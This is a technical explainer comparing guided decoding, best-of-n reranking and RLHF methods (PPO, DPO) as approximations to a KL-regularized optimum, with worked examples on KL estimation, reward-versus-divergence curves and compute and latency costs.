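# Guided decoding compared with best-of-n reranking and RLHF: what the experiments show

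## How guided decoding, reranking and RLHF use a reward model

Guided decoding, best-of-n reranking and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are three ways to steer a language model towards answers that people prefer. All three usually depend on a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single score for the answer's quality. They differ in when they use this score. Guided decoding uses it to adjust the language model's output while the answer is being generated. Best-of-n reranking generates several complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. RLHF uses the scores to train the language model, which then answers without the reward model.

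It makes sense to compare guided decoding, best-of-n reranking and RLHF because all three approximate roughly the same target, which has an exact formula. Much of the difference between them is in how each one departs from that target.

### The base model and the reward model

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

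p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here p is the base model, the language model before any of the compared methods is applied. It has usually already been fine-tuned after pre-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors. All later stages started from that fine-tuned model.

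Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair within a ranking. The reward model was a copy of the fine-tuned model with its last layer removed, so that it output a single number r(x, y) instead of token probabilities. Reward models are still usually built this way.

Turning human choices into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

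probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73% preference, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

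The reward model's loss depends only on the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to all of those rewards leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 2.1 means nothing on its own, and rewards for different prompts are not strictly comparable. The loss also uses only finished answers, which is a serious problem for guided decoding.

### The shared objective and its solution

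Maximising the reward alone is a bad idea. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model trained only to raise the score may end up exploiting its errors. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the answers in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Writing q for the distribution of answers that a method produces, the objective is to maximise

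average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from q − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from q, of log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)). It is zero when q and p are identical and grows as they become more different. Estimating it for a real decoder takes some care. β is the penalty for each unit of divergence.

This problem has a closed-form solution:

q⋆(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

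The probability of an answer under q⋆ is the base model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the scaled reward, then divided by the constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give a short proof that q⋆ maximizes the objective. For any q, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ q⋆). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is never positive and is zero only when q equals q⋆.

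Suppose the base model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 2. At β = 1 the weights are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 7.39, so B's share rises to 45%. At β = 0.5 it rises to 86%. An answer that the base model gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward.

Papers use conflicting notation for the strength parameter. For Rafailov and colleagues, β divides the reward, so a small β means strong steering. Some papers on guided decoding use β for a number that multiplies the reward. Others call this multiplier λ, but *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses λ for its inverse, the coefficient on the divergence penalty. Below, β is always the penalty coefficient and λ, the guidance weight, is always the multiplier. Neither value carries over between reward models with different scales, because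 only the ratio of reward to β matters.

Nobody can sample from q⋆ directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at each step, there are too many answers to add up, so q⋆ has to be approximated. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning and guided decoding as two approximations to the same solution.

### Guided decoding

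A guided decoder intervenes at every token. It takes the base model's probabilities for the next token, multiplies each one by a factor that reflects how good the finished answer is likely to be, rescales them to sum to one, and draws. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use this rule for a candidate token z:

q(z | text so far) ∝ p(z | text so far) × exp(λ × V(text so far, z))

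V is a value function that predicts the average reward of the finished answer if the base model writes the rest. At λ = 0 the output is the same as the base model's, and a larger λ gives V more influence. Scoring every token in the vocabulary can take a lot of compute, so some decoders score only the k most probable candidates and discard the others. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that takes the top k candidates, adds the weighted score to each one's log-probability, samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

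The value-function rule only approximates the token-level form of the closed-form solution. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) state the exact form in *Q♯*, a result known from earlier work. The exact factor for a token is the average of exp(r / β) over the base model's completions, whereas Mudgal and colleagues average the reward first and then exponentiate. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chances. The value-function rule treats them alike because their average rewards are the same. The exact rule gives them factors of 2.7 and 4.2 at β = 1, and at β = 0.25 the second token's factor is about 27 times the first's. The two rules nearly agree under weak steering but can favour different text under strong steering.

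The simpler rule is the exact optimum of a different objective, which penalizes divergence token by token and assumes that the base model will write everything after the current token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-answer one. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows in the setting of training that the product of such token-level optima equals q⋆ only when the accumulated rescaling constants come to the same total for every answer. So a guided decoder with a perfect value function could still produce a distribution other than q⋆.

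### Scoring unfinished text

A perfect value function is not available anyway, because the reward model is trained on finished answers, and its training loss does not constrain the scores of unfinished ones. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can fit the preference data perfectly and still give unfinished text any score. Their extreme case is a model that outputs zero for every token before the last and the correct reward at the last, so a decoder using it would get no guidance until the final token. ARGS, a guided decoder from 2024, nevertheless feeds unfinished text to an ordinary reward model. Another option is to complete the answer for each candidate token and score the completions, but this requires generating many full answers to choose one token. Most later work instead trains a dedicated scorer, of which there are three main kinds.

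**Value functions** predict the final reward from the text so far. In the simplest training method, the base model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the value function learns to predict that score from every prefix. Mudgal and colleagues also train one by matching its prediction at each prefix to the average of its own predictions one token later, and to the true reward at the end of the answer. This variant can learn from answers that the base model did not write. Zhou and colleagues predict the whole distribution of final rewards, which gives the exact factor for any β.

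**Partial-text reward models** keep the Bradley-Terry loss but apply it to fragments. Rashid and colleagues cut both answers of a preference pair to the same length and give the fragments the full answers' label, repeating this for every length. Chittepu and colleagues object that the fragment of a preferred answer need not be the better fragment. Rashid and colleagues' partial reply is that, with unlimited data, the score gap between two fragments gives the odds that the first becomes the preferred answer, so wrong labels average out. But in real datasets, most fragments longer than a few words occur only once. The odds also reflect how answers in the dataset continue, and the base model may continue the fragments differently.

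**Autoregressive reward models** have the architecture of a language model. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) define the reward of an answer as a sum of log-probabilities, one per token, and train the network on ordinary preference pairs of complete answers. One pass yields a score for every possible next token, and the decoder multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability raised to the power 1/β. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs only by a constant for each prompt. The proof concerns whole answers, however, and a decoder that rescales probabilities after every token need not reproduce the whole-answer distribution.

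### Best-of-n and blockwise best-of-n

In best-of-n reranking, the base model writes n complete answers independently, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. This avoids the problem of scoring unfinished text, because the reward model scores only complete answers, the kind of input it was trained on.

Best-of-n sets the strength through n instead of λ. In the example with answers A and B, best-of-6 returns B whenever it appears at least once in six draws. This happens 47% of the time, close to the 45% that the closed form gives at β = 1. The two do not match exactly in general, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling B's lead over A would leave the 47% unchanged but substantially raise B's probability under the closed form. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that an earlier proof that best-of-n converges to q⋆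 relied on several assumptions, including a language model without memory. They derive the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence without such assumptions, so one can measure how well best-of-n approximates q⋆.

Best-of-n reranking is limited to the answers the base model writes. If only one in ten thousand of them is good, n has to run into the thousands.

Mudgal and colleagues proposed blockwise best-of-n, which applies best-of-n selection repeatedly as the answer is generated. The method samples n continuations of M tokens each from the base model, keeps the one a value function scores highest, and repeats from there until the chosen continuation contains the end marker. If M is as long as the whole answer, this is ordinary best-of-n. With M = 1, it chooses one token at a time, as guided decoding does, but it selects among sampled tokens instead of reweighting token probabilities.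 Shorter blocks let the value function influence the answer more often, but they require relying on its scores for unfinished text.

### PPO and DPO

PPO and DPO change the weights of the language model so that ordinary sampling comes out near q⋆.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the classic RLHF algorithm, uses reinforcement learning because sampling discrete tokens prevents it from following the reward's gradient directly. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes each answer as an episode, each token as an action, and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. The model being trained writes an answer, and the reward model scores it at the end. Each token also incurs a penalty of β times the log-ratio between its probability under the current model and under the base model. A value model, often initialised from the reward model, estimates the reward still to come at each point, net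 of penalties. The update makes tokens that led to better results than expected more probable, and clipping limits how far each update moves the model.

PPO thus also needs a scorer for unfinished text, but only during training. This scorer has to be adjusted as the language model changes, while the value function in a guided decoder has a fixed target. Much current training replaces PPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which drops the value model and uses the average reward of several sampled answers as the baseline (Wu, 2025, *Sailing by the Stars*). However, most comparisons with guided decoding date from 2023 and 2024 and use PPO or DPO.

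DPO (direct preference optimisation) starts from the closed form and runs it backwards. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(q⋆(y | x) / p(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The intractable Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only gaps between answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

loss = −log σ(β log(q(w | x) / p(w | x)) − β log(q(l | x) / p(l | x)))

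where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. Training becomes a classification problem on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling in the loop. The log-ratio inside the loss is an implicit reward, and it splits into one term per token. A small model tuned with DPO can therefore also serve as a scorer for guiding a larger one.

Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of human choices, while the guided decoder and best-of-n use a particular reward model. A difference in results may therefore reflect the source of the preferences more than the method. To address this, Mudgal and colleagues used an online version of DPO, in which the model being trained generates two answers and the reward model is used to label one as preferred.

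### Practical differences

If all the methods reached q⋆ exactly, their answers would be statistically indistinguishable and the choice would come down to convenience. The conveniences differ a good deal:

| Method | What it needs from the base model | If the reward changes | Extra work per answer | When text can appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided decoding | Next-token probabilities | Replace the scorer | Scoring at every token | Token by token |
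| Best-of-n | Complete answers | Replace the reward model | n answers to write and score | After all n are finished |
| Blockwise best-of-n | Continuations of a given text | Replace the scorer | n continuations per block | Block by block |
| PPO and DPO | Weights, and hardware to train them | Retrain the language model | None | Token by token |

Many users can't retrain a model because they don't have access to its weights. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* that guidance can adapt models such as ChatGPT that customers reach only through an API. Guidance works only to the extent that the API exposes token probabilities, while best-of-n needs only the finished text.

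Replacing a scorer takes less compute than retraining a large model, especially when only the balance between objectives changes. Xu and colleagues train one autoregressive reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and set their weights for each user at query time. A value function, by definition, predicts the reward of what one particular base model will go on to write, so strictly speaking a new base model requires a new value function.

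RLHF uses a large amount of compute once, to retrain the model, while guided decoding and best-of-n reranking use extra compute on every query. Retraining therefore suits a service that answers millions of queries with one stable reward better than someone who tries a new reward every week and would have to retrain each time. The size of the scorer also matters. Xu and colleagues pair a 7-billion-parameter scorer with a 70-billion-parameter base model, so the large model generates only one answer per query, whereas best-of-n would have it generate n.

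Best-of-n does worst at streaming, the display of text as the model produces it, because it can show nothing until all n answers are complete. Mudgal and colleagues give an essay request as an example where users would not tolerate the wait. Their blockwise version holds back only M tokens at a time.

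## Measuring how far each method moves from the base model

Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it optimizes for reward: λ for a guided decoder, n for best-of-n, and β for PPO and DPO. Stronger settings give higher scores, so a paper could make almost any method score highest by running it at a stronger setting than the others. To avoid this, researchers usually run every method at several strengths and plot average reward against KL divergence from the base model. The better method gets a higher average reward at the same KL.

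There are two reasons to use KL this way. First, Mudgal and colleagues treat it as a rough measure of damage, because the further a model moves from the base model, the more likely it is to lose other abilities or to over-optimise, raising the score without improving the answers. Second, the closed-form optimum q⋆ has the highest average reward of any distribution with the same KL, so varying β gives the maximum average reward at each KL. Comparing a method with this maximum requires its KL, which is easy to measure for some methods and hard for others.

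### A two-token example

Suppose the base model writes two-token answers, where each token is A or B. The table gives the probability of each answer under the base model and under three methods. The last column gives the ceiling, which is the reward q⋆ earns when β is set so that its KL equals that row's KL. All logarithms are natural.

| | AA (reward 0) | AB (reward 2) | BA (reward 1) | BB (reward 1) | Average reward | KL | Ceiling at that KL |
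|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| Exact optimum q⋆, β = 1 | 0.160 | 0.296 | 0.272 | 0.272 | 1.136 | 0.220 | 1.136 |
| Guided decoding, λ = 1 | 0.124 | 0.230 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 1.105 | 0.211 | 1.127 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.160 | 0.190 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1.030 | 0.146 | 1.054 |

The guided decoder here has a perfect value function but still misses the exact optimum, because it picks A too rarely as the first token. The base model follows A with another A 80% of the time, so the average reward after A is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The average after B is 1. The decoder multiplies the two base probabilities, both 0.5, by e^0.4 and e^1, so it starts with A 35% of the time. The exact optimum starts with A 46% of the time.

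The figure of 0.4 is too low because it is calculated as if the base model will write the second token. The guided decoder will write it, and after an A it picks B 65% of the time instead of 20%. An answer that starts with A then earns 1.30 on average, with a KL penalty of 0.47 for the second token. The difference, 0.823, is the right value for A. Zhou and colleagues describe the exact value as the best reward still achievable after subtracting the penalty for further divergence. The exact rule, which averages exp(r) instead of r, gives the same number: log(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7.39) = 0.823. A decoder that used 0.823 in place of 0.4 would reproduce q⋆ exactly, because the two rules already agree at the second token, where nothing remains to be predicted.

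In this example the error is small, and the guided decoder gets about 95% of the largest reward gain possible at its KL divergence from the base model. But Zhou and colleagues construct simple cases in which guidance by the average reward provably fails to maximise reward or to stay close to the base model.

### Sampling the KL of guided, PPO and DPO models

Experimenters can estimate KL for guided decoders and retrained models by sampling answers from the steered model, computing each answer's log-probability under the steered model and under the base model, and averaging the difference. Mudgal and colleagues do this for their token-by-token decoders and for PPO and DPO. The estimate is especially easy for a guided decoder, which already has to compute both sets of next-token probabilities.

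The estimate is right on average but noisy. In the two-token example, a single answer from the guided decoder gives a log-ratio of 0.83 if it is AB, −1.17 if it is AA, and 0.26 if it starts with B. These average to 0.211, with a standard deviation of 0.57. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proposes a less noisy estimator. It still samples answers, but at each position it uses the exact KL between the two next-token distributions instead of the log-ratio of the sampled token. In the example, every answer starting with A contributes 0.52 and every answer starting with B contributes 0.04. The mean is unchanged and the standard deviation falls to 0.23, so the same precision takes about a sixth as many samples.

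Many guided decoders consider only the k most probable tokens, which moves them away from the base model even at λ = 0 and can distort their KL figures. If those k tokens hold 90% of the probability, discarding the rest adds −log 0.9, or 0.105, to the KL at every token. Over 100 tokens the total is 10.5, which is more than the KL of best-of-n at n = 60,000. This extra KL disappears if the base model used for comparison samples from the same k tokens, so a reported KL means little unless the paper specifies how the base model samples.

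### Upper bounds for best-of-n and blockwise best-of-n

Best-of-n does not come with a probability for the answer it returns. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact expression when no two answers have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a base-model answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n then returns y with probability F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. Finding F(y) precisely enough would take a huge number of samples, so papers use a formula instead:

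KL(best-of-n ‖ base model) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from ranking the answers. Each answer has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's answers that score below it. If every answer is very improbable, the rank of one random answer is uniform, and the highest rank among n answers has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL between this density and the uniform one is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 at n = 10 and 3.86 at n = 128.

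Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. If the base model has two equally likely answers, the true KL can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

The formula's error depends on the prompt. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. At n = 128, the error is therefore below 0.01 if δ is under about three in ten million. Long, open-ended answers often meet that condition, but short factual ones do not. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B for the capital of France, the formula gave a KL that was far too high even at n of about 20. They propose an estimator based on the base model's probability for the selected answer. It tracked the true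 KL closely in their tests, though it can be noisy when that probability varies a lot between runs.

Beirami and colleagues prove a similar bound on the KL for blockwise best-of-n, which multiplies log n − (n − 1)/n by the average number of blocks in an answer. For a 128-token answer in blocks of 32 tokens, with four candidates per block, the bound is 4 × 0.64, or about 2.5. This bound is likely to be looser than the one for whole answers, because the base model has fewer realistic options in a short block. Suppose the block is one token long and the base model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%. Best-of-10 then has a KL of at most 0.13, but the formula gives 1.40. A plot based on the bound therefore overstates the KL most for short blocks.

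Mudgal and colleagues, like many others, plot sampled KL estimates for some methods and upper bounds for others on the same axis. This makes best-of-n look worse than it is, because the bound places its points too far to the right. If best-of-n still comes out ahead on such a plot, its lead is real and may be larger than it looks, but a lead for guided decoding is less certain. In the two-token example, best-of-2 has a true KL of 0.146 and a bound of 0.193. A guided decoder tuned to a KL of 0.146 gets a reward of 1.043, which beats best-of-2 by 0.013. Tuned to 0.193, it gets 1.090, and its apparent lead grows to 0.060, more than four times as large.

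### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

In theory, best-of-n gets close to the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence from the base model, even though it has no explicit KL penalty. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a single base-model answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the same reward model and with ties counted as half a win. Intuitively, each of n + 1 random answers is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n chooses from n of them. When individual answers are improbable, the actual win rate is close to this limit.

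The highest win rate possible at a given KL is barely above that of best-of-n. If ranks are uniform, as in the derivation above, best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum at the same KL wins 67.6%. For best-of-10, the figures are 90.9% and just under 91.0%. So if a guided decoder beats best-of-10 by several points at a KL of 1.40, a better use of divergence can't explain the gap. More likely explanations are a judge that disagrees with the ranking reward model, or a base model that keeps repeating the same few answers.

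Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for reward. When n is the exponential of the KL budget, the average rewards of best-of-n and q⋆ converge as answers get longer, and so do the two distributions. But the proof assumes that the model picks each token independently of the previous ones and that the reward is a sum of per-token scores. Neither assumption holds for real language models and reward models. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the same question for models in which each token depends on earlier ones.

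Best-of-n can fall well short of the highest average reward possible at the same KL when rewards are very uneven. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-2 raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.145, but the optimum at the same KL is 0.174. Best-of-n does not get close to the ceiling until n is around 50. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can't favor an answer more strongly when that answer is far better than the rest. Its KL from the base model is also about the same on every prompt, even when all the answers are equally good.

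Two modified versions of best-of-n come closer to q⋆. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Its distance from q⋆ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but β is a second setting to tune. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead draw the number of answers from a Poisson distribution. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 above the minimum possible for the same average reward.

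### The best-of-n and PPO curves of Gao and colleagues

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did much to popularize plotting reward against KL in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models, mostly using a base model of 1.2 billion parameters. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized against a proxy with best-of-n and PPO and tracked the gold score.

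Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

PPO: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6), then confirmed that it held up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

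PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to decline from it. Best-of-n selects from what the base model writes, so its KL grows only with log n. PPO starts each update from the result of the previous one, and without a KL penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as exact, so any error in it means they understated best-of-n's advantage in KL.

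When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike and PPO reached the higher peak, so the KL comparison does not show that PPO gave worse answers. Their main PPO runs also had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised.

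### What equal KL leaves out

KL measures every change to the distribution, whether or not it affects quality. A model that switched to British spelling would move away from the base model without its answers getting better or worse. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes increase KL without affecting reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little increase in KL.

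Errors in the reward model can also harm one method more than another at the same KL. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that theories of reward and KL guarantee nothing about true quality when the reward model is wrong. Their analysis focuses on coverage, which measures how many times more likely a target distribution of good answers makes each answer than the base model does, averaged over the target's answers. Despite its name, a high coverage number means that the base model covers the good answers poorly. If C is the coverage number and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on base-model answers, any method that works by sampling and scoring falls short of the target by at least ¼ × √C × ε in the worst case.

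KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which hides extreme values. A target that makes all of its answers ten times as likely as the base model does has a KL of 2.3 and a C of 10. A target that gives 20% of its probability to answers the base model writes less than once in a million tries, and otherwise keeps the base model's proportions, can also have a KL of 2.3, but its C is about 48,000. A reward model that is accurate on typical answers may have had no training examples like those rare ones.

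The benefit of moving further from the base model also depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied both the KL budget and the number of comparisons M used to train the proxy. Performance grew roughly with the square root of whichever was smaller, log M or the KL budget. Past a certain point, more divergence gains nothing without more data, and the amount of data has to grow exponentially with the divergence. A KL of 5 may therefore be useful with one reward model and too high to add anything with another, so comparing curves from different papers is risky.

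KL is a poor guide to how much compute a method needs. A guided decoder or a PPO model can reach a KL of 10 while generating a single answer, by adding 0.1 at each of 100 tokens. Best-of-n has to generate about 60,000 answers to reach the same KL.

Best-of-n can rank above another method when the two are compared at equal KL, and below it when they are compared at equal compute. Beirami and colleagues compare it with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps generating answers until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. By their formulas, at a KL of 1.40, best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time against the base model and rewind-and-repeat wins 87.7%. But rewind-and-repeat generates only about four answers per prompt on average to reach that win rate. If it is allowed ten on average, it wins 95% of the time, at a KL of 2.30.

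## Counting the computation spent on each answer

Comparing methods at equal compute requires an estimate of how much computation each answer takes. Nearly all of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, so the amount depends mainly on the number of parameters and the number of tokens. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) uses a common convention of two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model performs about 14 billion operations for every token it processes or generates.

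### Cost per token

B is the computation needed to run the base model on one token, and S is the same quantity for the scorer. The ratio ρ = S/B is roughly the scorer's parameter count divided by the base model's. The table gives the computation spent per token of the answer that the user receives, with k = 10 in the last two columns.

| Method | Cost per token | Scorer 1/20 the size of the base model | Scorer the same size |
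|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or DPO | B | 1 B | 1 B |
| Guided decoding, one pass scores all tokens | B + S | 1.05 B | 2 B |
| Guided decoding, k candidates scored separately | B + kS | 1.5 B | 11 B |
| Best-of-n | n(B + S) | 1.05n B | 2n B |

A PPO or DPO model is the same size as the base model and answers without a scorer, so each token takes the same computation as a base model token, B. A guided decoder also runs the base model once per token, but adds scoring. In the algorithm that Rashid and colleagues use, the scorer runs on each of the k candidates, which adds kS, where S is the computation for one scorer pass. An autoregressive reward model scores the whole vocabulary in one pass and adds only S. Best-of-n generates n tokens for every token it returns, and the reward model reads all of them, for a total of n(B + S). Blockwise best-of-n with n continuations per block uses the same amount.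 Han and colleagues give equivalent formulas for retrained models, best-of-n and guidance with k candidates.

Counting model calls can be misleading because the generator and the judge may differ greatly in size. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore reports generator passes and judge passes separately. For example, one generator pass and five judge passes per token make six in total, and so do five generator passes and one judge pass. But if the judge is a twentieth the size of the generator, the first combination takes as much computation as 1.25 generator passes and the second as much as 5.05.

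### Matched n

The matched n is the number of answers that best-of-n can generate and score for the price of one guided answer. Setting n(B + S) equal to B + kS and dividing by B gives

matched n = (1 + kρ) / (1 + ρ)

With ten candidates and a scorer a twentieth the size of the base model, best-of-n uses as much computation as guided decoding at a matched n of 1.5/1.05, or about 1.4. Even best-of-2 uses 40% more computation than guided decoding. If the scorer is as large as the base model, matched n rises to 11/2, or 5.5, so the fair comparison is with best-of-5 or best-of-6. Matched n always lies between 1 and k, so under these assumptions guided decoding with k candidates never uses more computation than best-of-k.

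A one-pass scorer has a matched n of exactly 1, whatever its size. Best-of-1 returns the base model's only sample whatever its score, so any real reranking takes at least twice as much computation as this kind of guidance. Such a scorer is hard to make accurate. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes a reward model that rates every next token at once. Han and colleagues tried a similar value function with 32,000 outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary. It did worse than scoring candidates separately, apparently because rare tokens hardly ever appeared in the training data and the outputs for those tokens stayed close to arbitrary.

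The formula assumes that both methods use a scorer of the same size. If best-of-n ranks with a different reward model, the denominator becomes 1 plus the ratio of that model's size to the base model's. Han and colleagues guided a 7-billion-parameter model with a value function of the same size and 20 candidates, which uses 21 B per token. Best-of-128 needs at least 128 B, which agrees with their statement that guidance needed at least six times fewer operations.

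### Caching and long prompts

Matched n also depends on caching. A transformer can store its intermediate results for the text so far and compute only the new token, if later tokens don't change the results for earlier ones. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) uses a scorer with this property for that reason. Without a cache, the scorer has to reread the whole answer so far for every candidate at every step. For a 200-token answer with ten candidates, it would process 201,000 tokens instead of 2,000. With the small scorer from the first example, this rereading raises matched n from 1.4 to about 49.

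Even with a cache, each new token attends to all the previous ones. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) counts this as four extra operations per layer, per unit of the model's width, for each token of context. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a context of 1,000 tokens adds about 4% to the 14 billion operations. The extra operations reach 14 billion at about 27,000 tokens, so the simple formula is fine for short chats but not for very long documents.

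The prompt doesn't affect the comparison if best-of-n processes it once and shares the cached result among all n answers, because both methods then use B + S of computation per prompt token. If best-of-n processes the prompt again for every answer, it needs much more computation. Suppose the task is to summarise a 1,000-token article in 100 tokens, using ten candidates and a scorer the size of the base model. Reprocessing the prompt for each answer then lowers matched n from 5.5 to 1.4.

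### Operations and waiting time

The number of operations is a poor guide to how long the user waits. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, timed generation and scoring in best-of-n on one GPU. A 3-billion-parameter model took 7,084 milliseconds to write about 500 tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 60 milliseconds to score them. The reward model did more than twice as many operations in less than 1% of the time.

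Most of the difference comes from memory traffic. To write a token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, and it can't start on the next token until it has chosen the current one. At two bytes per weight, writing 500 tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model means reading about 3,000 gigabytes. The reward model can process all 500 tokens together, so the GPU needs to read that model's 16 gigabytes of weights only once.

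A GPU can use each read of the weights to advance many answers at once, which helps best-of-n. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, note that waiting time barely depends on n as long as the answers fit in memory. In their setup, 120 answers fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU, so best-of-480 would take four such GPUs, or four times as long on one. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) measures latency by the longest chain of tokens a system must write in sequence. For best-of-n, that chain is the longest of the n answers, which is usually somewhat longer than a typical one.

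Guided decoding can't spread out its work this way, because the scorer needs the base model's candidates before it can start, and the base model needs the chosen token before it can continue. The scorer can process the k candidates as a batch, so ten candidates don't take ten times as long as one. If the scorer is as large as the base model, a reasonable estimate is that guidance with ten candidates takes twice as long as ordinary generation, although it does 11 times as many operations. Best-of-5 does about the same amount of computation as guidance and would finish in roughly half the time. A one-pass scorer has an advantage here too, because it needs only the text so far and can run on a second GPU while the base model computes its own probabilities.

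*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found a similar trade-off in reasoning tasks. One long chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than several chains in parallel. But a 32-billion-parameter model generated only 22.7 tokens per second in a single chain, so parallel generation did better under a time limit.

Best-of-n benefits more from parallel generation when the hardware is less busy. On a GPU serving one person, the extra answers use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A busy server already uses that capacity for other people's queries, so generating six answers for one user leaves less for everyone else. For operators of such servers, who care about throughput (the number of answers per second across all users), n(B + S) is closer to the real computational load of each answer.

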